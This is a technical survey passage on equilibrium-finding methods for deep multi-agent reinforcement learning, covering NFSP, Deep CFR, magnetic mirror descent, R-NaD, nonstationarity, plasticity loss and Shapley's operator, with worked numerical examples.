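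Averaging parameters instead of policies works better when the networks have similar parameters. With parameters of 1.1 and 0.9, the policy produced by the averaged parameters differs from the average policy by only 0.0005. A running average of recent parameters is therefore a reasonable approximation to the average of recent policies. But the proofs for fictitious play and CFR need an average over all of training, during which the policies can change completely.

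In games with several moves, the average also has to weight each past policy by how likely the player's own choices under it are to reach the situation, as CFR does with its tables. A player can get these weights without calculating them by drawing one past policy at random before each game and following it to the end. Each policy then appears in a situation in proportion to its weight, so a network can learn the average by imitating a record of the player's moves.

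### Training a second network on past play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which gives each agent two networks. The first estimates action values from recent games, and the action with the highest estimate is an approximate best response to the other players. The second imitates the agent's own past best responses, so it approximates their average.

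The imitation network needs examples from all of training, but the memory that holds them is finite. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, Heinrich and Silver used a memory of 2 million moves. Once it was full, they added the nth move with probability 2,000,000/n, replacing a random stored move. This procedure, *reservoir sampling*, gives every move so far the same chance of being in the memory. When they kept only the most recent moves, training diverged.

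An agent that always plays its average policy never produces any best responses to imitate. NFSP agents therefore use the best-response network in 10% of games and the average network in the rest, choosing before each game starts. As a result, opponents learn to respond to this mixture instead of the average policy. With a 50/50 mixture, progress in Leduc stalled.

NFSP's best responses are also only approximate. Leslie and Collins proved in 2006 that a generalized form of fictitious play keeps its convergence guarantees with approximate best responses if the errors shrink to zero, but there is no guarantee that a trained network's errors will. The imitation network adds its own error. Heinrich and Silver's evidence that the whole system approaches equilibrium is experimental.

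*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) introduces Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's table of regrets with a network. In each iteration the program explores part of the game, trying every action for one player and sampling a single action for the opponent and for chance. At each information set it visits, it estimates how much better each action would have done than the current policy and adds these estimates to a reservoir memory. It then trains a new network from scratch on everything in the memory. The network learns the average of the estimates, which is proportional to the total regret. This is sufficient because CFR uses only the regrets' relative sizes to choose the next policy. The program stores the policies in a separate memory, and after the last iteration it trains another network to learn their average.

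For flop hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em with over a billion information sets, Brown and colleagues used a network with 98,948 parameters. That is more than 10,000 information sets per parameter, so the network can't treat them as separate problems, as the original proof does. Their theorem allows for this with an extra term. With high probability, and with large enough memories, a player's regret R after T iterations satisfies

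$$\frac{R}{T}\le c_1\frac{N}{\sqrt T}+c_2\,N\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where N is the number of her information sets and ε is the amount by which the network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest achievable. The constants depend on the payoff range and the number of actions, and c₁ also depends on how much of the game each iteration explores.

Only the first term vanishes with more training. The theorem is useful because it shows that the network's errors don't build up from one iteration to the next, but its numerical guarantee is far too weak. With a billion information sets, three actions and a payoff range of 1, a guaranteed regret of 0.01 per iteration would require typical prediction errors of about 10⁻¹², far below the rounding error of the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use.

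The bound also applies to the true average of the policies, so the final network's error in imitating that average must be added to it. It doesn't cover the weighting that Brown and colleagues preferred in practice, which counts later iterations more heavily.

### Storing every network

The imitation step can go wrong even if the regret networks are perfect. Steinberger (2019) points out in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that a program which explores only part of the game in each iteration may, for example, visit an information set in only 2 of 100 iterations. The memory then holds only two of the hundred policies for that information set, and no network can recover the rest.

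Steinberger's alternative is to keep the regret network from every iteration. Before each game, the agent draws one of them with probability proportional to its iteration number and plays the policy it implies until the game ends. This reproduces the average strategy exactly if the regret networks are exact, and otherwise adds no error beyond theirs. He compared it with Deep CFR in Leduc using the same regret networks for both, and his method, which has no imitation network, was less exploitable.

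Networks of this size need little storage. Each takes under 400 kilobytes, so 25,000 fit in 10 gigabytes. The same number of networks with a billion parameters each would need about 100 terabytes. Keeping only a random subset saves space, but it made the results in Leduc worse.

### Learning from one action at a time

Deep CFR explores by trying several actions from the same position, which requires a simulator that can return to that position. An agent that learns only by playing sees the result of one action and has to correct for how rarely it takes that action. Suppose it takes an action 1% of the time and the action always earns 1. The standard correction divides the reward by the probability, so the estimate is 100 in about one game out of a hundred and 0 in the others. The estimate's mean is right, but its standard deviation is about 10. Over several moves, the correction divides by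 the product of their probabilities.

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how two earlier methods deal with this. DREAM (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) trains a network to predict each action's value and applies the correction only to the prediction's error. If the network predicts 0.9 in the example above, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.9 when the agent takes the action and 0.9 otherwise. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to about 1. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

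ESCHER, which McAleer and colleagues published in 2023, computes regrets directly from the predicted values, without dividing by probabilities. That removes the source of the extreme estimates, but any error in the predictions carries over into the regrets. Xu and colleagues note that ESCHER therefore needs accurate predictions, which take a lot of training.

Their own method, from November 2025, imitates newer variants of CFR that converge much faster with tables. After every iteration, many of these variants reset an action's total regret to zero if it is negative. Suppose an action's regret is −5 in one iteration and +3 in the next. Plain CFR has a total of −2 and still avoids the action, while a variant that resets has a total of 3 and starts playing it immediately. If the two regrets came in the opposite order, the variant's total would be 0. A memory that pools all past samples can't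 reproduce this because it doesn't record their order.

Xu and colleagues instead take the previous network's output, set it to zero if it is negative, shrink it slightly, and add the latest sample. They train each new network on the result. This is a form of *bootstrapping*, in which a network's training target contains another estimate, so an error in one network can pass to the next. The method converged faster than DREAM in most of eight test games. In flop hold'em it won an average of 11.6 chips per game against five rule-based opponents, while DREAM lost 2.0, although beating fixed opponents doesn't show that a policy is hard to exploit. The theorems behind the method establish the average value of its training targets but don't show that its policies converge. The method still needs an imitation network for the average strategy.

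### A pull that turns rotation into contraction

A different approach is to change the learning rule so that the last strategy converges, which makes averaging unnecessary. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, do this with *magnetic mirror descent* (MMD). If q_t(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy, the next policy is

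$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\right].$$

The first term favours actions that currently do well. The second penalizes distance from a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet", and α sets the strength of the pull. The third penalizes distance from the current policy, so η acts as a step size. Distance here is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

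$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

With two actions, the update is easiest to follow in terms of the log-odds ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the first action:

$$\ell_{t+1}=\frac{\ell_t+\eta\,\Delta q_t+\alpha\eta\,\ell_\rho}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

Here Δq_t is the first action's advantage over the second and ℓ_ρ is the log-odds of the reference policy. In matching pennies with a uniform reference, ℓ_ρ is zero. Let a and b be the two players' log-odds. Close to equilibrium, the first player's advantage from heads is about −b and the second player's is about a, so

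$$a_{t+1}\approx\frac{a_t-\eta b_t}{1+\alpha\eta},\qquad b_{t+1}\approx\frac{b_t+\eta a_t}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 + η²)/(1 + αη)².

Without the pull, α is zero and the factor is 1 + η², so the players spiral outward as in gradient descent-ascent. The game moves the players at right angles to the line between them and the equilibrium, which makes them rotate, while the pull moves them along that line towards the equilibrium. With α = η = 0.1, the squared distance falls by about 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps the players are at 0.7% of their starting distance from the equilibrium.

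The penalty makes the game strongly monotone. Sokota and colleagues prove that if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff, the divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per step, which is the rate in the example.

The players converge to a *regularized equilibrium*, which is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. In matching pennies it coincides with the Nash equilibrium only because the reference was already at that equilibrium. With a uniform reference, it is called a *quantal response equilibrium*. At the regularized equilibrium, no deviation increases a player's payoff minus her penalty, so a deviation can raise her payoff by no more than it raises her penalty. In a one-shot game with n actions and a uniform reference, the penalty is at most α ln n, so exploitability is also at most α ln n. For three actions and α = 0.1, that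 bound is 0.11.

A weaker pull brings the two equilibria closer together but slows the learning. At the largest step size the theorem allows, learning takes about a hundred times as many steps when α is divided by ten.

### Moving the reference

*Regularized Nash dynamics* (R-NaD) removes the gap by repeatedly updating the reference policy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) used it in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* to train DeepNash, which reached expert level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Each player pays a penalty for deviating from their reference policy and receives the opponent's penalty, so the game stays zero-sum. The players learn until they reach the regularized equilibrium, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

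Their example is matching pennies with a penalty weight of 0.2 and a reference policy that shows heads 99.9% of the time for both players. At the first regularized equilibrium, the player who wants the pennies to match shows heads 89.6% of the time and her opponent 26.3%. This pair is still poor, with an exploitability of 0.63. With these policies as the new reference, the next equilibrium has an exploitability of about 0.14, and the one after that about 0.02. Close to the Nash equilibrium, each reset cuts the remaining distance by a factor of about five.

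According to *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while MMD is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues also tried two variants of MMD, one with a pull that weakens over time and one with a reference that trails behind the current policy. Both approached Nash equilibrium in small games, about as fast as CFR or faster, but the evidence for them is experimental.

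These convergence proofs all cover tabular strategies with exact values. In games with several moves, the MMD proof also requires the *sequence form*, which describes a strategy by the probability of each whole sequence of the player's own actions. A policy network handles one situation at a time, and Sokota and colleagues have no convergence guarantee for MMD used this way, although it converged in their tests. The R-NaD proof for games with several moves covers continuous-time learning.

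The pull can still work in a very small network. In the one-parameter version of matching pennies, plain gradient learning keeps the quantity C constant. If the players' payoffs include the penalty with a uniform reference, C falls continuously until both players play heads and tails with equal probability. In larger networks, where situations share parameters, the pull in one situation can move the policy the wrong way in another, and the proofs no longer apply.

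DeepNash changes the reference after a fixed number of steps, 10,000 at first and 100,000 later, while the exact procedure changes it only once training reaches an equilibrium. DeepNash also blends the old and new references during the first half of each period. The new reference comes from a running average of the network's parameters in which each new step gets a weight of 0.1%, so the average mainly covers the last few thousand steps.

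The network also gave every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. An agent that blunders with probability 0.1% per move will blunder at least once in 39% of games in which it makes 500 moves, and a patient opponent can wait for the blunder. Perolat and colleagues therefore finished the training with a version of the policy that drops actions below a 3% threshold and rounds the remaining probabilities. They could not check how exploitable the resulting policy was, because finding a best response in Stratego is computationally infeasible.

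### When the reference lags behind

A moving reference creates a new risk. If the reference is too old, the penalty pulls the policy back towards strategies that the agent has already learned to avoid. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) studies this problem and replaces R-NaD's periodic snapshot with a running average of the network's parameters. It is a June 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, so its results need replication.

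If the program replaces a snapshot every K updates, the snapshot's age rises from 0 to about K, with a mean of K/2. A running average that gives each new network a weight of w has a constant average age of about 1/w. With K = 200 and w = 0.01, both are about 100 updates old on average, but the snapshot is 200 updates old just before the program replaces it.

Savcı compared these settings in a zero-sum version of the two-player Coin Game, using ten random seeds at each of four penalty weights. He counted a run as collapsed if a newly trained opponent could earn a positive return against the final policy. None of the 40 GARIP runs collapsed, compared with 10 of the 40 R-NaD runs.

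He proposes that collapse depends on the reference's greatest age. When he matched the two methods on that age, the advantage disappeared. With a greatest age of 200 updates, for example, 25% of runs collapsed under each method. Over all the settings he tried, the rates were 25% for GARIP and 32% for R-NaD, a difference that could easily be chance. The 40 runs are also weaker evidence than they look, because the failures seem to cluster at particular penalty weights. In a separate test at a weight of 0.5, no R-NaD run collapsed.

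The result is therefore a reason to choose K carefully, but only weak evidence that running averages are better in general. It also doesn't carry over directly to DeepNash. DeepNash's reference could be 100,000 steps old, but the harm from an old reference depends on how far the policy has moved since. Savcı also did not test changing the reset period during training, as DeepNash did.

For table games, Savcı proves that GARIP converges if it starts near the equilibrium, the equilibrium uses every action, and the steps are small. The pull causes no bias once the policy stops changing, because the policy then equals its own average. Convergence from any start is a conjecture, and he found that a strong pull can make learning stall at an exploitability of about 0.1. The pull can also hurt when it isn't needed. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, ordinary self-play improved steadily without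 cycling, and its agent beat the GARIP agent in 59% of games.

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, do without a reference altogether. They use the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory. Let g(a) be the amount by which action a would beat the player's current policy, or zero if it wouldn't. The probability of a then changes at rate

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=g(a)-\pi(a)\sum_{a'}g(a').$$

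The last strategy converges to equilibrium in one-shot zero-sum games when payoffs are exact, but not when they are noisy, because the rule counts positive errors and ignores negative ones. If an action is exactly as good as the current policy but its measured advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability, g(a) averages 0.5 instead of 0, so the rule keeps adding probability to that action.

Zhang and Stella prove that the final error is proportional to the size of the noise, σ. They measure error as half the sum of the squares of the gains g(a), so the largest gain available to a player is at most a multiple of √σ. Cutting that bound to a tenth requires 100 times less noise, which means averaging 10,000 times as many samples. They also built a neural-network version for games with several moves, but the noise theorem applies to one-shot games with tabular strategies.

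## What happens when every agent's opponents are also learning?

To improve its policy, an agent needs to know how well each action does against its opponent's current policy. A deep agent has to estimate this from games it has already played, and the opponent may have changed since then. Each agent's learning problem keeps changing as the other agents learn, which is called *nonstationarity*.

### Why single-agent proofs need a fixed environment

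The simplest value estimate is a running average. Each time the agent takes an action and earns a reward r, it updates its estimate V of that action's value:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V).$$

If the step size α is 1/n at the nth update, V is the average of all the rewards so far, which approaches the true mean by the law of large numbers. Convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, extend this idea to many states. They assume that the probabilities of rewards and next states stay fixed, that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and that the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

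A learning opponent breaks the first assumption. In matching pennies, one player wins if the pennies match. If her opponent shows heads with probability q, showing heads earns her q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. If the opponent shows heads 50% of the time while she tries heads 1,000 times, then switches to 90%, the true value of heads rises from 0 to 0.8. Her running average for heads is only 0.4 after another 1,000 tries, and it takes 9,000 tries after the switch to reach 0.72.

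Many deep agents have the same problem because they train on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. If half the games in the buffer come from before the switch, the estimated value of heads is also 0.4, which is too low but still favours the right action. If the opponent instead moves from 90% heads to 40%, the true value of heads is −0.2, but the same mix of old and new games gives an estimate of 0.3, so the player keeps showing heads when tails would be better.

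A learner with a constant step size forgets old games faster. With α = 0.01, the error in its estimate falls by 90% in about 230 tries. But individual wins and losses keep the estimate fluctuating by about 0.04 around the true value of 0.8. These fluctuations vanish only if the steps shrink, and a learner with shrinking steps can only keep up with an opponent who is also slowing down.

### Low regret against arbitrary opponents

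In one-shot games, a low-regret learner copes with any opponent, so it doesn't need a fixed environment. Researchers have tried to extend this result to *stochastic games*, also called Markov games, in which the players' actions determine both their rewards and the next state.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, show that the extension fails if the learner can't see her opponent's actions. Their game works like a combination lock. At each of H steps the learner sees a label, 0 or 1, and picks one of two actions. The right action depends on the label and on a secret bit for that step, and she earns the high reward only if she is right every time. The opponent randomizes the labels in every episode, so nothing she sees along the way tells her whether she is on track. She can only guess whole combinations, and with 30 steps there are about a billion.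 Over K episodes, her regret is at least of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\right\},$$

so it grows in proportion to K until she has played about 2^H episodes.

Counterfactual regret minimization guarantees low regret against any opponent, but the regret bound grows with the number of information sets. A game with two possible labels at each of 30 steps has about a billion information sets.

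Seeing the opponent's whole policy after each episode doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example with a single state, two actions and H steps, in which the learner wins if her last action matches her opponent's. The opponent plays a new random sequence in each episode, so every learner wins half the time. A policy chosen in hindsight, when all the sequences are known, can use the opening moves of each to match its last action. The learner's regret therefore grows by about a half per episode, which reflects an unreasonably strong benchmark more than a bad learner. The paper also shows that low regret is possible if either the benchmark policies or the opponent's possible policies are limited enough.

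Tian and colleagues use an easier benchmark, the value of the game. Their algorithm's total shortfall from this value grows like K^(2/3), even if it never sees the opponent's actions. This guarantee keeps the learner from losing much more than it has to, but it is too weak for the proof that low regret leads to equilibrium. For example, two players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step earn exactly the value of the game, yet both remain fully exploitable.

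The lower bound doesn't apply to self-play, where the designer controls both players. But *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves a limit for general-sum stochastic games that applies even when the designer controls every player and knows the game. If PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no polynomial-time algorithm can give every player low regret in every such game. The proof needs only two players if their policies depend only on the current state and step. If their policies can use the whole history, it needs three players and a slightly stronger assumption. Regret here is measured against policies that can use history. When regret is measured only against policies that ignore history, *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) obtains low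 regret for players who all run the same algorithm.

### One slow player and one fast player

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) restores convergence in two-player zero-sum stochastic games by making one player learn much more slowly than the other. Each player sees the state, the reward and its own action, and follows an ordinary policy gradient estimate. The policies are tabular, and each player mixes in a little random exploration.

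To reach an error of ε, the slow player uses a learning rate proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player one proportional to ε^6. For ε = 0.1, these differ by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants. The fast player therefore faces an almost fixed opponent and can stay close to a best response. This in turn gives the slow player a fixed problem. If x is her policy, y is her opponent's and V(x, y) is the payoff she wants to minimize, she is in effect descending on

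$$\Phi(x)=\max_y V(x,y),$$

which doesn't change during training. V isn't convex in x, but if the opponent is fixed, any policy with a nearly zero gradient is nearly a best response, provided that play reaches all the relevant states often enough. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that after N episodes, where N is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x_i)\right]-\min_x\Phi(x)\le\varepsilon.$$

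A policy drawn at random from the slow player's training history is therefore close to optimal on average. The theorem guarantees nothing about her last policy or about the fast player.

Matching pennies shows why it leaves out the fast player. Let the payoff be xy, where x is the slow player's strategy and y is the fast player's, each ranging from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). If x changes at rate −η_x y and y at rate η_y x, then x²/η_x + y²/η_y stays constant. As y swings between −1 and 1, x stays within √(η_x/η_y) of zero, which is about 0.006 for the rates above. The slow player's probability of heads therefore stays within 0.3 percentage points of 50%, while the fast player swings between always showing heads and always showing tails. A designer who wants a good policy for both seats has to train twice, reversing the roles the second time.

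The players also have to agree in advance on which one will learn more slowly. Self-play with a single network can't do this, because both players share the same parameters. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to function approximation, and whether the extragradient method would converge with equal learning rates. The method did converge with equal rates in their experiments on small games, including some that don't meet the usual conditions for a proof.

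### Two players who learn at the same speed

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives a convergence guarantee for the current policies of two players who follow the same rule and don't see each other's actions. In each state, the players face a small matrix game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with the estimated value of the next state. Because these games change whenever the value estimates do, the algorithm keeps the estimates fixed until the players have acted in every state at least once, then changes them by a small, capped amount. Policies therefore learn faster than values, and the difference in speed is the same for both players.

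After t rounds, the duality gap of the current policies is at most of order t^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For a 2023 algorithm by Cai and colleagues in the same setting, cutting the corresponding bound to a tenth takes more than a billion times as many.

The proof assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L, whatever policies the players use. Most board and card games fail this condition, because a player can avoid some positions forever. The bound on the gap is also very loose for long games. Suppose each player has two actions, L is 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, so that rewards 100 steps ahead still matter. The formula then guarantees a gap below a tenth of the largest possible total reward only after about 3 × 10¹⁸ rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

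Convergence is much faster if one program controls both players. In *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026), each iteration computes the value of both players' current policies, solves the resulting table game in every state, and adopts the solutions as the new policies. The plain version of this procedure can cycle, and earlier fixes either made one player compute a full best response or kept a separate estimate of the equilibrium values. Li instead adds a penalty to each table game and reduces it over time. The number of iterations then grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The method avoids nonstationarity because neither player treats the other as part of the environment, but the program must evaluate every pair of actions in every state.

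### Stale data, lost plasticity and forgetting

Deep training adds problems that these tabular proofs don't cover. One is the stale replay data from the matching pennies example. A standard correction, *importance sampling*, weights each stored game by how likely the opponent's action is now compared with when the game was played. If the opponent has moved from 50% heads to 90%, old games in which she showed heads get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The old half of the buffer then gives heads a value of 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is correct. This correction requires the learner to know or estimate the opponent's old and new policies. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) reports that such a correction significantly improved independent Q-learning on a StarCraft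 task, but gives no figure. Policy gradient agents mostly avoid the problem by discarding each batch of games after using it.

Another problem is *plasticity loss*, in which a network gradually becomes less able to fit new targets. Part of the mechanism may be *dormant neurons*, units whose output is close to zero for nearly every input. A ReLU unit that always outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, so training can't reactivate it. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons still appeared when single agents trained on a fixed dataset. Their number fell when the targets were fixed as well, which suggests that changing targets are the main cause. Removing the dormant neurons didn't affect performance. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unclear whether dormant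 neurons cause the loss or only accompany it.

A learning opponent also changes the targets, so it could plausibly make plasticity loss worse. The multi-agent evidence so far comes from cooperative teams. In *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained teams with QMIX and QPLEX. In both methods, each agent's network estimates the value of its own actions, and a *mixing network* combines these estimates into a value for the team. In a one-step game, two agents learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first. On their return, their value estimates settled at a larger error than before, with gradients close to zero and unusually large weights. Teams returning to a familiar task also did worse than newly initialized networks with the same training budget. This distinguishes plasticity loss from simple forgetting, since a network that had only forgotten the task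 could learn it again.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to *stagnant neurons*, whose gradients are very small relative to their weights. These neurons were concentrated in the mixing network and also appeared when a team trained on only one task. Errors rose when the researchers artificially made neurons stagnant, but blocking a neuron's gradients would slow learning whatever caused the original loss. Their repair is better evidence. It adds a trainable copy with new weights to each affected neuron without changing the neuron's current output, and it raised win rates more than the other repairs they tried.

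*PRIME* (2026), a paper on drone communication networks, cites earlier work in which dormant neurons in QMIX became more common as teams grew. It also finds that agents trained together can differ by 5–18% in the number of dormant neurons in their policy layers. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) describes work on plasticity in multi-agent coordination as sparse. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a learning opponent.

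A network can also forget how to play against old opponents, because training on the situations it still encounters can change its outputs in those it no longer encounters. Suppose bluffing loses an average of 1 chip in situation A and 0.5 in situation B, and the network's estimates for the two share parameters, so that raising the estimate for A by 1 raises the estimate for B by 0.8. The opponent then starts folding in A, so that bluffing there gains 1 chip on average, and stops playing into B. Training raises the estimate for A from −1 to +1, which also raises the estimate for B from −0.5 to +1.1. If the opponent later returns to B, the agent will bluff there and lose chips.

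In the clearest measurement from a game, Heinrich and Silver found that training diverged when the imitation network kept only recent examples. Their experiment shows what happens to an average policy without old data, but it doesn't measure how much a best-responding agent forgets about earlier opponents.

### Trained agents compared with replicator dynamics

Training results also depend on the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices, including a network's starting weights. In a game, one agent's early luck changes the data the other agent learns from, and the other agent's response then changes the first agent's data.

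Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied such effects by treating the agents' parameters as a single moving point. They compared its path with *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. For one player with two actions, the probability p of the first action changes at rate

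$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the first action's current advantage over the second. The model has no sampling noise, exploration or neural networks.

The experiments used four two-action games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies, Stag Hunt (where both players gain by coordinating) and Chicken (where each wants the other to give way). With small learning rates, policy gradient and tabular Q-learning roughly followed the predicted paths. Deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network, sometimes departed from them. In matching pennies their cycles expanded, and in Chicken they drifted towards defection.

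The researchers then measured how the deep Q-networks behaved late in training. The spread is the size of the covariance matrix of the agents' parameters, and it is small if the parameters have settled. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the rate at which nearby points on the path move apart. The *correlation dimension* is about 0 for a single point, 1 for a loop, and a non-integer above 1 for a chaotic path. The averages below are over eight seeds. Simple Spread is a larger game in which three agents cooperate to cover a set of landmarks.

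| Game | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.55 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Simple Spread | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |

Matching pennies stands out. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also used recurrence plots, which mark pairs of times at which the agents were in nearly the same state. The plot for matching pennies has evenly spaced diagonal lines, a sign of regular cycles, so they interpret the game as cycling. But its Lyapunov exponent is positive, which is a sign of chaos by their own definition. At 0.039, it means that small differences double about every 18 steps. Noise can also push nearby points apart, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the game is chaotic.

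Small changes in settings had large effects. In matching pennies, a discount factor close to 1 suppressed the cycles. A little random exploration at the end of training produced cycles, while a lot left almost no pattern. With no exploration, the agents settled at a fixed point, but not necessarily a good one. A deep Q-network that doesn't explore always plays its highest-valued action, so barring exact ties, the agents' policies were deterministic. In matching pennies, any pair of deterministic policies has the worst possible exploitability, 1.

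In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with one common form of exploration ended at one of two fixed points. Different parameters can produce the same policy, so the runs may have ended less differently than this suggests. The study measures stability but not exploitability. Most of its games are tiny, so it can't show how often larger agents cycle. However, it shows that deep Q-networks can depart from the model's predictions even in games with two actions.

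### Centralized critics, opponent models and pools

A *centralized critic* is a value network that takes every agent's observations and actions as input during training, while each agent's policy still uses only its own observations. In matching pennies, the matching player always wins 1 when both players show heads and loses 1 when she shows heads and her opponent shows tails. A critic can safely learn these values from old games because they stay the same when the opponent's strategy changes. If the opponent now shows heads 90% of the time, the expected value of showing heads is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In games with several moves, the critic's targets still change, because the value of a pair of actions depends on how everyone plays afterwards.

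A perfect critic wouldn't stop the cycles either, because gradient learners circle the equilibrium in matching pennies even with exact gradients. Papoudakis and colleagues describe several successful methods with centralized critics but mention no convergence proof for any.

*Opponent modelling* methods try to predict what the other agents will do. Most of the ones in the survey train a network for this and have only experimental support. A few methods instead predict how the opponent will learn, and some of these have proofs. Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010 that each player should follow her gradient against the opponent's next policy instead of the current one. In the xy game, this gives

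$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,(y_t+h\,x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,(x_t-h\,y_t),$$

which is exactly the extragradient step, so the players approach equilibrium. Zhang and Lesser proved convergence to Nash equilibrium for games with two players and two actions each.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018, goes further by having each player also account for how its own policy affects the opponent's next learning step. LOLA agents learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the method fails to converge in some games. Stable Opponent Shaping, which Letcher and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines the two approaches and has a convergence guarantee. Letcher's later impossibility theorem means no such guarantee can cover all smooth games. These methods also require knowing or estimating the opponent's parameters and learning rule, which is easier in a simulator than against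 an unfamiliar opponent.

A *pool of past opponents* is simpler. The program saves copies of the agent during training and picks opponents at random from the current and earlier versions. This keeps old strategies in the training data, so the agent is less likely to forget how to beat them. It also makes the environment change more slowly, because adding one policy to a pool of 99 changes only 1% of the mixture. Papoudakis and colleagues say such pools helped agents handle a wider range of opponents in Go and in simulated physical contests.

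The closest convergence proof is for fictitious play, in which each player plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies. A deep agent usually takes only a few gradient steps towards that best response, and the proof covers the average of the policies, not the newest one. In matching pennies, for example, the best response to any pool of past policies that isn't perfectly balanced is to show the same side every time. The network from the last round of training can therefore lose every game to an opponent who knows its policy, however large the pool is.

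## What goes wrong when action values are estimated by a network?

A program that controls both players and sees both players' actions can avoid much of the trouble that learning opponents cause. If it stores its action values in a table, there is also a proof that the values converge, whose central idea dates from 1953. The proof does not apply when a network estimates the values, and the errors can then grow during training even if the opponent never changes.

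### Shapley's operator and minimax-Q

Shapley (1953) introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games*. He also proved that the zero-sum version has a value when players discount later payoffs, as recounted in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018).

Let Q(s, a, b) be what player 1 can expect if the players choose actions a and b in state s and play optimally afterwards. For a fixed s, these numbers form a payoff table. The value of that small matrix game, val Q(s), is what the state is worth to player 1. The correct Q therefore satisfies Q = TQ, where

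$$(TQ)(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\mathrm{val}\,Q(s').$$

Here r is the immediate payoff, P gives the probability of each next state, and γ is the discount factor. T is *Shapley's operator*, written for action values.

If the entries of two payoff tables differ by at most δ, so do the values of the two games, because a strategy that guarantees v in one guarantees at least v − δ in the other. So for any two estimates Q and Q′,

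$$\begin{aligned}|(TQ-TQ')(s,a,b)|&\le\gamma\max_{s'}|\mathrm{val}\,Q(s')-\mathrm{val}\,Q'(s')|\\&\le\gamma\max_{s',a',b'}|Q(s',a',b')-Q'(s',a',b')|.\end{aligned}$$

Each application of T multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less, so repeated applications converge to the correct values.

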